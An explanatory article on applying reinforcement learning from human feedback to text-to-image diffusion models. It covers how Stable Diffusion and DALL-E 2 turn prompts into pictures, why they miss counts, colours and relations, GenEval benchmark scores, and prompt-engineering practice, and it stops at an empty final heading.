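# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for text-to-image diffusion models, and the problem of following the prompt

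## How a diffusion model draws from a prompt, and how human feedback trains a language model

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture in many small denoising steps, guided by a written description called the prompt. The two best-known early examples, both from 2022, are OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which came from researchers at LMU Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI. The developers of Stable Diffusion published its weights, so outside researchers could retrain it, which they could not do with DALL-E 2. Both models make convincing pictures that often miss part of the prompt. A user who types "two green dogs in a city" may get one dog, or two brown ones. Prompt following is how fully a model's pictures show what the prompt describes.

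Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that researchers first developed for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied to language models. People judge a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and researchers then train the model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. In 2023 researchers began applying RLHF to image models, hoping it would help them follow prompts as it had helped language models follow written instructions.

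### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

The prompt about the green dogs comes from *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), an early attempt to train Stable Diffusion on human judgments. Stable Diffusion processes a prompt using a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder, in that order. This design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), with one change to the text encoder.

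The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. Rombach and colleagues trained their encoder together with the denoising network. Stable Diffusion instead uses the already trained text encoder from CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks, one for text and one for pictures. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). This contrastive training moves a picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. In Stable Diffusion the CLIP encoder is frozen (training never changes it), so the denoising network depends on the information in CLIP's vectors, which represent word order and relations between things poorly.

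The model denoises a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. Working on pixels is slow. Rombach and colleagues cite about five days for a strong pixel-based model to produce 50,000 pictures on one A100 graphics processor. So they first train an autoencoder, whose encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers and whose decoder restores it. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with a few numbers in each.

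To make a new picture, the program fills such a grid with random noise. This noise is called the seed, and a different seed gives a different picture for the same prompt. The denoising network takes in the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the text vectors, and estimates the noise in $z_t$. A sampler uses this estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent, and the loop repeats. The pixel-based models that Rombach and colleagues discussed take 25 to 1,000 steps. At the end, the decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

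The text enters each step through cross-attention. Every location in the latent produces a query vector, every token produces a key vector and a value vector, and the network computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V .$$

The softmax turns the match between a location's query and each token's key into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the average of the tokens' values under those weights. Ideally, the locations where the dogs will appear put much of their weight on "green" and "dogs", and the background locations do not. The formula doesn't enforce this, so the network has to learn it from data.

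Most popular samplers also add a little fresh randomness at each step. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, write one step as a draw from a normal distribution,

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big),$$

where $c$ is the prompt, the network supplies the mean $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler fixes the spread $\sigma_t$ in advance. A finished picture is the end of a chain of such draws.

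### What the denoising loss rewards

Training runs the process backwards. The training program takes a picture with its caption $y$, encodes the picture as a latent $z_0$, picks a step $t$ at random and mixes in noise $\epsilon$, so that $z_t=\alpha_t z_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, with more noise and less picture at higher $t$. The network sees $z_t$ and the caption and has to recover the noise. With $\tau(y)$ for the text vectors, the loss is

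$$L=\mathbb E_{z_0,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2\right].$$

Later papers credit this noise-prediction method to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). A good estimate of the noise is as useful as a good estimate of the picture, since $z_0=(z_t-\sigma_t\epsilon)/\alpha_t$.

Training with this loss favours pictures that resemble the captioned training pictures. When the noise is heavy, many pictures could have produced the same noisy latent, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average over all of them, weighted by how well each fits the latent and the caption. The prompt matters to the extent that captions helped to predict pictures in the training data. The loss has no separate term for the number of dogs or their colour, so a missing second dog adds to the loss only through the squared error it causes in the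 noise estimate, as an error in the texture of the pavement does.

Stable Diffusion learned from pictures and captions scraped from the web, and captions leave some things out. Black and colleagues give the example of file size. People rarely mention it in a caption, so no wording of a prompt will get the model to produce a picture of a given file size. Counts and spatial relations are a less extreme case, because captions do mention them, though how often and how accurately depends on who wrote the captions.

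### Classifier-free guidance

In practice, most people sample with classifier-free guidance, which pushes each denoising step further in the direction the prompt indicates. An older technique, classifier guidance, did this with the gradient of a separate image classifier, which had to be trained on noisy images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) removed the need for that classifier by randomly blanking out the conditioning information during training, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. The paper's experiments used class labels. For a text-to-image model, the blank is an empty caption, and the last rounds of Stable Diffusion's training dropped 10% of the captions for this purpose.

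At each sampling step the network then makes two predictions, which the sampler combines. In the notation of *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022),

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big],$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty caption and $s$ the guidance scale. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts noise of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At $s=0$ the result is 0.20 and the prompt has no effect. At $s=1$ it is 0.30, the ordinary prediction. At $s=7.5$ it is $0.20+7.5\times0.10=0.95$, more than three times what the network predicted with the prompt in hand. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,y)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, so that $s=1+w$. A guidance strength of zero means "ignore the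 prompt" in one notation and "no extra push" in the other.)

The justification comes from Bayes' rule, which implies that if both predictions were exact, their difference would point in the direction that makes a noisy latent more recognisable as a picture of $y$. Real networks are not exact, and Ho and Salimans caution that the difference need not match the gradient of any classifier. The technique works anyway, and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted it, as *Generative Models* (2026) recounts. A strong push reduces diversity, because different seeds then produce similar pictures.

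The guidance formula can worsen errors in prompt following because it multiplies whatever difference the prompt made to the prediction, including mistakes. If the model has wrongly applied "green" to the buildings when the prompt used it for the dogs, a higher guidance scale makes the buildings greener.

### DALL-E 2 and flow-matching models

DALL-E 2 puts an extra stage between the words and the picture. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, first train a network called the prior, which takes a caption and generates a CLIP image embedding: the vector that CLIP's picture encoder would assign to a suitable picture. A diffusion model, the decoder, then draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels from that embedding, and two further diffusion models enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. With $z_i$ for the embedding, the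 chain is

$$P(x\mid y)=P(x\mid z_i,y)\,P(z_i\mid y).$$

The prior generates two embeddings and keeps the one closer to the caption's CLIP vector.

To measure how much the extra step helps, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small version of the full system and a small decoder that works directly from CLIP's text vectors, then had people compare the results. People preferred the full system 57.0% of the time for photorealism and 53.1% of the time for similarity to the caption, each with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The second figure is barely distinguishable from chance. The decoder also receives the caption itself through a separate path. The researchers kept this path hoping it would supply what CLIP misses, such as which attribute belongs to which object, but found that it helped little.

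Imagen went another way and, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes, combined a simpler architecture with T5-XXL, a very large network pretrained on text.

Many image models since 2024 are strictly speaking flow-matching models, close relatives of the diffusion model. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux both belong here, though *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls them diffusion models "for convenience", and much of the literature does the same. A flow-matching model learns a velocity, that is, the direction and speed at which a noisy latent should move at each moment. In the version that Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used for Stable Diffusion 3, the path between a training picture $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ is a straight line,

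$$z_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon ,$$

so the velocity along it is simply $\epsilon-x_0$, and the network trains to predict that. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$. In the basic version all the randomness sits in the starting noise.

Straight paths are appealing because a perfectly straight one could be followed in a single step, which is much faster than the many small steps a curved path needs. The model's path is not perfectly straight, because at any noisy point the network can only predict an average over the many lines that pass nearby. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) note this limitation of their own straight paths in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, and show that the older diffusion paths are special cases of their framework. When Esser and colleagues ranked 61 training formulations, the plain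 straight-line version placed behind a standard noise-prediction model (average rank 5.67 against 2.88, where lower is better). It took the lead, at 1.54, only when they concentrated training on the middle noise levels, where the prediction is hardest.

The change matters less for prompt following than the new name suggests. Velocity and noise are interchangeable. On the straight path, a velocity $v$ gives the noise as $\epsilon=z_t+(1-t)\,v$. The loss is still a squared error on captioned pictures, with no check that the picture shows what the caption describes.

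### How human feedback trains a language model

Language models had a similar gap. A model like OpenAI's GPT-3 learns to predict the next token of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to close this gap in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The method they used to train the resulting InstructGPT models became the template for the work on image models.

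Training began with demonstrations. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. But writing good responses is slow, and imitation shows the model what to do without showing it which of its own responses are worse.

The second stage therefore used comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from the models, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt. A reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$, then trained on the loss

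$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores thus stands for a probability. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of one point predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a lead of three points predicts 95%. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the human demonstrations scored zero on average.

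The judgments are noisy. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and in cross-validation, reward models predicted the choices of contractors left out of the training data with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model reflects the preferences of a particular group of people and much of their disagreement.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets the reward model's score. No person takes part in this loop, so it can run on as many prompts as the computing budget allows (here about 31,000). The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method: it makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and it limits how far any one update can go. Leaving aside an optional term that Ouyang and colleagues added to protect performance on standard language benchmarks, training maximises

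$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen model from the demonstration stage. The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those same responses. This average is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart. A response that is twice as probable as it was under the frozen model contributes $\log 2\approx0.69$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized relative to reward.

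The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It was trained on responses of a certain kind, so its scores for very different responses are extrapolations. Without the penalty, training will produce responses that score well without deserving to, which Ouyang and colleagues call overoptimization.

A little algebra shows what the objective can do at best. For a given prompt its maximum is

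$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, scoring one point above another response multiplies a response's odds relative to the other by $e^{2}\approx7.4$. The method therefore reweights responses the original model could already produce. An uncommon response can become the usual one, but a response with a probability near zero needs a much higher reward than the others, or a very small $\beta$, to appear at all.

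For pictures, $y$ becomes a picture and $\pi_\theta$ becomes the image model in the formulas, but the probability of an output does not carry over directly. A language model computes the exact probability of every token it writes, whereas there is no practical way to compute the probability of a whole picture under a diffusion model.

### Two senses of "RLHF"

In the strict sense, RLHF means learning a reward from human judgments and then using reinforcement learning to train the model to increase that reward, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Many people also use the term loosely for any training on human judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, trains a model directly on preference pairs. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists DPO among several methods that do not need to learn a reward function, so it is RLHF only in the loose sense.

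The image literature uses "RLHF" in both the strict and the looser sense, and some of its work falls between the two. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, people rated pictures yes or no, and a reward model learned to predict their answers. These steps fit the strict sense, but the image model then trained on a likelihood objective that weighted each picture by its reward, with no policy gradient. Black and colleagues treat this as a single round of a cruder method, reward-weighted regression, which becomes a form of reinforcement learning when the rounds repeat.

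Even the strict sense of RLHF doesn't specify what people judge. Black and colleagues use the term for one of their experiments, in which the reward came from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings of how attractive pictures look. The predictor scores a picture without using the prompt, so a high score is no evidence that the picture follows it. Another of their experiments trained for prompt following, but without new human judgments. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt.

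## Why the picture misses part of the prompt

Researchers who tested DALL-E 2 in the months after its release found examples of each common kind of failure, including wrong counts and misplaced colours. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried 14 deliberately hard prompts. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, focused on relations such as "on" and "pushing". Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, studied words that affect more of the picture than they should.

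| Kind of failure | What the prompt asked for | What DALL-E 2 drew | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | A tomato on top of a pumpkin, seen from above | Both tomato and pumpkin in only 2 of 10 pictures | Marcus and colleagues |
| Wrong count | A pear cut into seven pieces | Seven pieces in 1 of 10 pictures | Marcus and colleagues |
| Colour on the wrong object | A fish and a gold ingot | A golden fish in 12 of 12 pictures | Rassin and colleagues |
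| Wrong spatial or other relation | A monkey touching an iguana | Pictures that 11% of raters, on average, accepted as a match | Conwell and Ullman |
| Ignored negation | An oil painting of a couple in a downpour with no umbrellas | An umbrella in 5 of 10 pictures | Marcus and colleagues |
| Garbled writing | A baseball game between Supreme Court justices and the FBI | Gibberish wherever lettering appeared | Marcus and colleagues |

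The kinds of error overlap. If the tomato is missing, it can't be on top of the pumpkin, so a low score for relations may be partly due to missing objects.

### The first tests of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Marcus and colleagues used DALL-E 2 at its default settings to generate ten pictures per prompt. At least one picture was entirely right for 5 of the 14 prompts, but no prompt produced ten correct pictures. The model did well when a prompt named only two or three objects, and it usually showed a requested property somewhere in the picture, though sometimes on the wrong object. It failed completely on a prompt that chained three relations together (a ball on a pyramid, the pyramid behind a car, the car above a toaster). How much these failures matter depends on the use, since an illustrator who can pick the best of ten pictures needs only one success. Because the researchers chose prompts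 they expected to cause trouble, the results don't show how often the model fails on ordinary requests.

Conwell and Ullman ran a more systematic test with eight physical relations, such as "in" and "under", and seven that involve an agent, such as "kicking" and "helping". For each relation, they made five prompts by drawing random pairs from a list of 12 objects and agents, with some constraints to keep the prompts sensible. The 75 prompts, with 18 pictures each, gave 1,350 pictures. Each of the 169 participants saw ten prompts, each with its pictures in a grid, and ticked every picture that matched the prompt.

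On average, participants accepted 22.2% of the pictures (95% confidence interval 18.3 to 26.6). They accepted 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for relations involving an agent. Conwell and Ullman suspect that participants were generous with the second group, because someone who sees one robot touching another under the words "a robot helping a robot" may decide that it could count as helping. The relation with the highest acceptance rate was "touching", at 42%.

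Random pairing produces requests like "a box on a knife", which few users would type, so 22% probably understates how well DALL-E 2 did in everyday use. But familiar scenes would have been a poor test of relations, since a model that has seen many spoons in cups can draw another. When *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) repeated the experiment on DALL-E 3, agreement was higher for every relation. It exceeded 80% for "on", "near" and "in", which had all been below 40% with DALL-E 2.

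Rassin and colleagues found that the picture can also contain something extra. Given "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", DALL-E 2 drew both the animal and a wooden bat in 11 of 12 pictures. Across 17 prompts containing a word with two meanings, 80.3% of pictures showed both meanings. Here too, the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke the problem, and writing "fruit bat" instead of "bat" fixed it.

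They also tested whether properties leak from one object to another. DALL-E 2 might draw golden fish anyway, so as a control they removed "gold" from "a fish and a gold ingot", and got no golden fish in 12 pictures. Across six such pairs of prompts, the leaked property appeared in 97.2% of pictures for the original prompt and 15.2% for the control. Nouns leak as well. "A zebra and a street" produced a pedestrian crossing in 10 of 12 pictures, and "a zebra and a gravel street" produced none.

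Rassin and colleagues report only preliminary trials on Stable Diffusion. Leakage seemed rarer, and they think this is partly because the model so often failed to follow the prompt at all.

### How GenEval scores a picture

Human raters are slow and expensive, so *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector instead. It became the usual benchmark for prompt following. Its 553 prompts come from six templates, one for each skill it tests.

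| Skill | Template | Prompts | A picture passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | a photo of a [object] | 80 | the detector finds the object |
| Two objects | a photo of a [object A] and a [object B] | 99 | it finds both |
| Counting | a photo of [two, three or four] [objects] | 80 | it finds exactly that number |
| Colours | a photo of a [colour] [object] | 94 | the object is there in that colour |
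| Position | a photo of a [object A] [left of, right of, above or below] a [object B] | 100 | both are there, in that arrangement |
| Attribute binding | a photo of a [colour A] [object A] and a [colour B] [object B] | 100 | both are there, each in its own colour |

GenEval takes its object names from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 types of object. The detector, Mask2Former, was trained on the same collection. It returns a box, an outline and a confidence for each object it finds, and GenEval ignores anything below a confidence of 0.3. GenEval raises this threshold to 0.9 for counting, because the detector tends to report extra copies of an object at low confidence. To check a position, GenEval compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. To check a colour, it crops the picture to the object, paints the background grey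 and uses CLIP to choose among the colour names.

A picture scores 1 if everything the prompt asked for is there and 0 otherwise. Ghosh and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt, averaged within each skill, and then averaged the six skills. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 this gives

$$\frac{0.97+0.38+0.35+0.76+0.04+0.06}{6}\approx0.43 .$$

Two easy skills, single objects and colours, account for about two thirds of that total, so a model can score 0.43 and still almost never place one object to the left of another when prompted to.

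On 1,200 pictures, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88%). In the next table, the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from Ghosh and colleagues, and those for the other models are published scores collected in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026). The table leaves out single objects, on which every model scores at least 0.97.

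| Model | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
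| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| FLUX.1 dev (2024) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1 (2025) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

FLUX.2 dev, the successor to FLUX.1, also scores 0.87 according to *Mage-Flow* (2026).

The true figures for recent models are higher still. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge the pictures again and found that GenEval's detector wrongly fails many good ones, lowering the score by a net 17.7 points in the worst case. By human judgment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets 96.7% of GenEval right when a language model first expands the prompts, so the benchmark has very little room left to show improvement.

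Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 harder prompts with three to ten elements each, counting every object, attribute, number and relation as an element. A typical one asks for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. The best model, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of the prompts entirely right. Errors compound, so if each element had an independent 85% chance of being right, a seven-element prompt would be entirely right about a third of the time. Counts, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing" caused the most trouble, and success fell close to zero on the longest prompts.

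*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) went further, with 801 prompts chosen to be at the limit of what current models can do, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The best image model tested, Google's Nano Banana Pro, fully satisfied 23.9% of the prompts, including 41.5% of those about written text, 17.1% of those about quantity and precision, and 11.2% of those about spatial and 3D reasoning. Like the 14 prompts of 2022, these prompts show where a model fails but very little about how often it disappoints ordinary users, whose simpler requests, such as two green dogs, will probably succeed in 2026.

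### Captions that leave things out

Researchers have proposed several causes for these failures, some better supported than others. The best-documented cause is the poor quality of web captions, many of which are alt text, the short description attached to a picture on a web page. Raters in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) gave alt text an average of 2.9 out of 5 for how faithfully and completely it described the picture. Short captions from a purpose-built captioning model scored 3.58, and long ones scored 4.3.

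Filtering doesn't solve the problem of poor captions. The dataset DataComp-1B keeps about 1.3 billion of 12.8 billion captioned pictures after several rounds of automatic checks, but *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) still describes its captions as relatively low in quality.

A photograph of two dogs with the caption "our dogs at the park" teaches a model nothing about the word "two". Models probably handle negation badly for a related reason. People caption what a photograph shows and seldom mention what is absent, so the word "umbrella" nearly always appears with a picture of an umbrella. That would explain the couple in the downpour, though Marcus and colleagues could not check because they had no access to DALL-E 2's training data.

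*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* reports that retraining a model on better captions improved its pictures. This suggests that the bad captions had done harm, and that the model had not learned enough from the good ones to make up for them.

### A loss with no check on the request

If prompt following suffers because the denoising loss has no term for it, more training with that loss should eventually stop helping. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of the five Stable Diffusion 1 releases, since each one after the first continued the training of an earlier one. Ghosh and colleagues measured overall GenEval scores of 0.41, 0.44, 0.43, 0.42 and 0.43 for versions 1.1 to 1.5, with random variation of about 0.01. Further training after version 1.2 did not improve prompt following.

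This is weak evidence against the loss in particular, because all five releases also shared a text encoder, an architecture and a source of captions, and any of these could have limited their scores. Other diffusion models scored higher in the same tests, including IF-XL, from the research group DeepFloyd, which reached 0.61.

### Does the text encoder ignore word order?

A bag of words records which words a sentence contains but not their order, so "a black jacket and a blue sky" and "a blue jacket and a black sky" are the same. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP treats captions this way. They gave CLIP a picture with its true caption and a caption with the parts swapped, and recorded which one it matched to the picture. Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP was right 62% of the time for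 attributes, 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute CLIP's insensitivity to word order to its contrastive training. The captions that compete for a picture mostly describe different things, so the words alone, in any order, are usually enough to identify the right one. When the researchers shuffled the words in captions, most models lost little of their ability to match captions and pictures. They suggest that this insensitivity is why image generators built on CLIP get relations wrong, but they didn't test any image generators.

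Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found the same near-random matching on artificial scenes with two objects, with 50% to 56% correct. But when they trained a simple linear classifier to read an object's attribute, such as its colour, from the caption's vector alone, it was right at least 99% of the time on combinations it had never seen. Some of that accuracy doesn't require information about which attribute belongs to which object, because the same classifier reached 85% on a text encoder that the researchers had deliberately trained to ignore those pairings. The remaining gap is still large enough to support their conclusion that CLIP's text vector holds the information about which colour goes with which object, and that the comparison between text and picture loses it.

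This matters for Stable Diffusion because its denoising network receives CLIP's text vectors and doesn't have to rely on CLIP's matching, so it could in principle learn to read the colours correctly. Koishigarina and colleagues left out spatial relations and negation, so it remains open whether the same holds for them.

Changing the encoder seems to help. Stable Diffusion 2.0 replaced the encoder of version 1 with a larger one trained on different data, and its GenEval score was 0.51, compared with 0.43 for version 1.5. The score for attribute binding rose from 0.06 to 0.15, but the score for position barely changed, from 0.04 to 0.06.

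Results from the three sizes of DeepFloyd's IF model suggest that the text encoder is only part of the problem. All three use T5-XXL, the same encoder as Imagen, but their image-generating networks differ in size. The smallest model scored 0.14 on attribute binding, about the same as Stable Diffusion 2.0 with its CLIP-type encoder, and the largest scored 0.35. Enlarging the image networks therefore improved attribute binding, but position scores stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 at every size.

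### Unfamiliar prompts and rare combinations

Users' prompts also differ from the captions a model learned from. Early models learned from alt text, which is often a fragment and resembles neither a description nor a request. Some later models learned from long machine-written captions, while users may type only a few words. *CogView3* (2024) identifies this second mismatch as a problem and uses a language model to expand short prompts.

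In an audit by Kamath and colleagues, human judges found that FLUX.1 dev satisfied 73.1% of GenEval's short prompts and 95.3% of longer versions of the same prompts. The model's weights were identical in both cases, so it was able to draw most of what it had missed on the short prompts.

Models also struggle with combinations that rarely appear in their training data. Conwell and Ullman found that raters accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". The relation is the same in both prompts, so the gap is probably due to how often the training pictures showed each pair touching. Similarly, DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but had trouble with a cup on a spoon.

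Ghosh and colleagues roughly measured this rarity by using CLIP to search LAION-5B, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion, for real pictures matching GenEval's prompts. The search succeeded for 89% of single-object prompts, 22% of two-object prompts, 3% of position prompts and none of the attribute-binding prompts. CLIP is bad at these distinctions, so it surely missed some matching pictures. Still, Stable Diffusion 1.5 also did worst on position and attribute binding. It did better than the search on two-object prompts, scoring 0.38, so it was doing more than reproducing combinations it had seen. Unusual pairings of object and attribute were still a recognised difficulty in late 2025, when *DraCo* (2025) used a benchmark devoted to them.

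Failure to render written text may be another example of a picture missing part of the prompt. *Mage-Flow* reports a test of long passages on which FLUX.1 dev scores 0.607 in English and 0.005 in Chinese, while Qwen-Image scores about 0.94 in both. A model that can form letters in one script but not another probably had too little training data in the second, or has a text encoder that can't process it.

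### Which of these a reward could address

Of these causes, human feedback addresses the denoising loss most directly, because it can add a reward for matching the prompt, which the loss doesn't check. This reward can also make up for some of what captions omit. A judge can count the dogs in a generated picture even if nobody wrote "two" in the caption of a training photograph. Using training prompts from users also gives the model practice with the way users write.

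Whether training can help with rare combinations depends on how rare a correct picture is. With a KL penalty, a reward advantage of $\Delta r$ can multiply a picture's odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. Suppose 4% of the pictures for some prompt are correct, which is Stable Diffusion 1.5's average on position. The odds are 1 to 24, and making them even requires $\Delta r/\beta=\ln 24\approx3.2$. With $\beta=0.5$, a correct picture would have to score 1.6 points above an incorrect one, which is quite achievable. But a 4% average can also come from a few prompts that often succeed and many that never do. For 9 of the 14 prompts that Marcus and colleagues tried, none of the ten pictures was right. Training that samples ten pictures for such a prompt has no correct one to reinforce.

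A frozen encoder sets a harder limit, because if it gives two different prompts the same vectors, no reward can train the denoising network to tell them apart. The results of Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that this limit doesn't apply to colours, since the information reaches the network and training only has to get the network to use it. There is no comparable evidence for spatial relations or negation.

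The reward model also has to detect the mistake. A reward based on CLIP's matching score would be close to chance at distinguishing a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere from one of a blue cube and a red sphere, so training on it would do little for attribute binding, however long it ran.

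## What prompt engineering does, and what it cannot repair

Most users can't retrain an image model, so when a picture disappoints them, they reword the prompt, add keywords and generate again until they get the picture they want. This is called prompt engineering. People do it either because the picture looks dull or crude, or because it lacks something they requested, such as the second of two green dogs. Most of the well-known tricks improve a picture's looks but do little to add what is missing.

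### What users type

The practice is slightly older than Stable Diffusion. In 2021 hobbyists were using VQGAN+CLIP, a system that adjusts a picture until CLIP rates it as a good match for the text. They noticed that adding "unreal engine", the name of a video-game engine, to a prompt made the results look much better. Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, spent three months making pictures with this system and following its users on Twitter, and sorted the parts of their prompts into six types.

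| Type | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject term | "an old car in a meadow" | Names what to draw |
| Style modifier | "oil painting", "by Francisco Goya" | Sets a style or medium |
| Image prompt | A link to a picture | Shows a subject or style instead of naming it |
| Quality booster | "trending on artstation", "highly detailed" | Makes the picture more attractive or more detailed |
| Repeating term | "space whale. a whale in space" | Strengthens a subject or style |
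| Magic term | "control the soul" | Adds variety and surprise |

Users of Stable Diffusion adopted the same vocabulary. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 14 million pictures and 1.8 million distinct prompts from the chat server where early users tried the model. Common phrases included "highly detailed", "intricate" and "greg rutkowski", the name of a contemporary illustrator. Most prompts were about 6 to 12 tokens long, but there was also a spike at 75 tokens, where Stable Diffusion cuts prompts off, so many users were evidently adding words that had no effect. Wang and colleagues point out that these early users were probably enthusiasts, so novices may well write differently.

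Word order seems to matter less than word choice, at least for how an image looks. In *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Liu and Chilton (2021) combined 12 subjects with 12 styles and phrased each combination in nine ways, such as "an abstract painting of love" and "love in the style of abstract art". Two annotators with art backgrounds looked for pictures that were clearly better or worse than the rest. Liu and Chilton found no significant difference between phrasings (p = 0.55) and advise users to concentrate on keywords. The test is weak because the annotators agreed about as often as chance would predict, and because the model tested, VQGAN+CLIP, is not a diffusion model. It also doesn't cover prompts in which word order changes the meaning, such as "a cup on a spoon".

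Some systems let users attach weights to words. One prompt that Oppenlaender found mixes the styles of two artists 75 to 25. PromptCharm, a research tool that *VisualPrompter* (2025) describes, lets users adjust how much attention the model gives each keyword.

Users can also change the guidance scale, and a bad setting can produce an image unrelated to the prompt. One user in the DiffusionDB collection requested Superman with a scale of −1 and got a bowl of soup, because a negative scale pushes each denoising step away from the prompt. Across the collection, images made with higher scales had fewer gross mismatches with their prompts.

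### Why the keywords work

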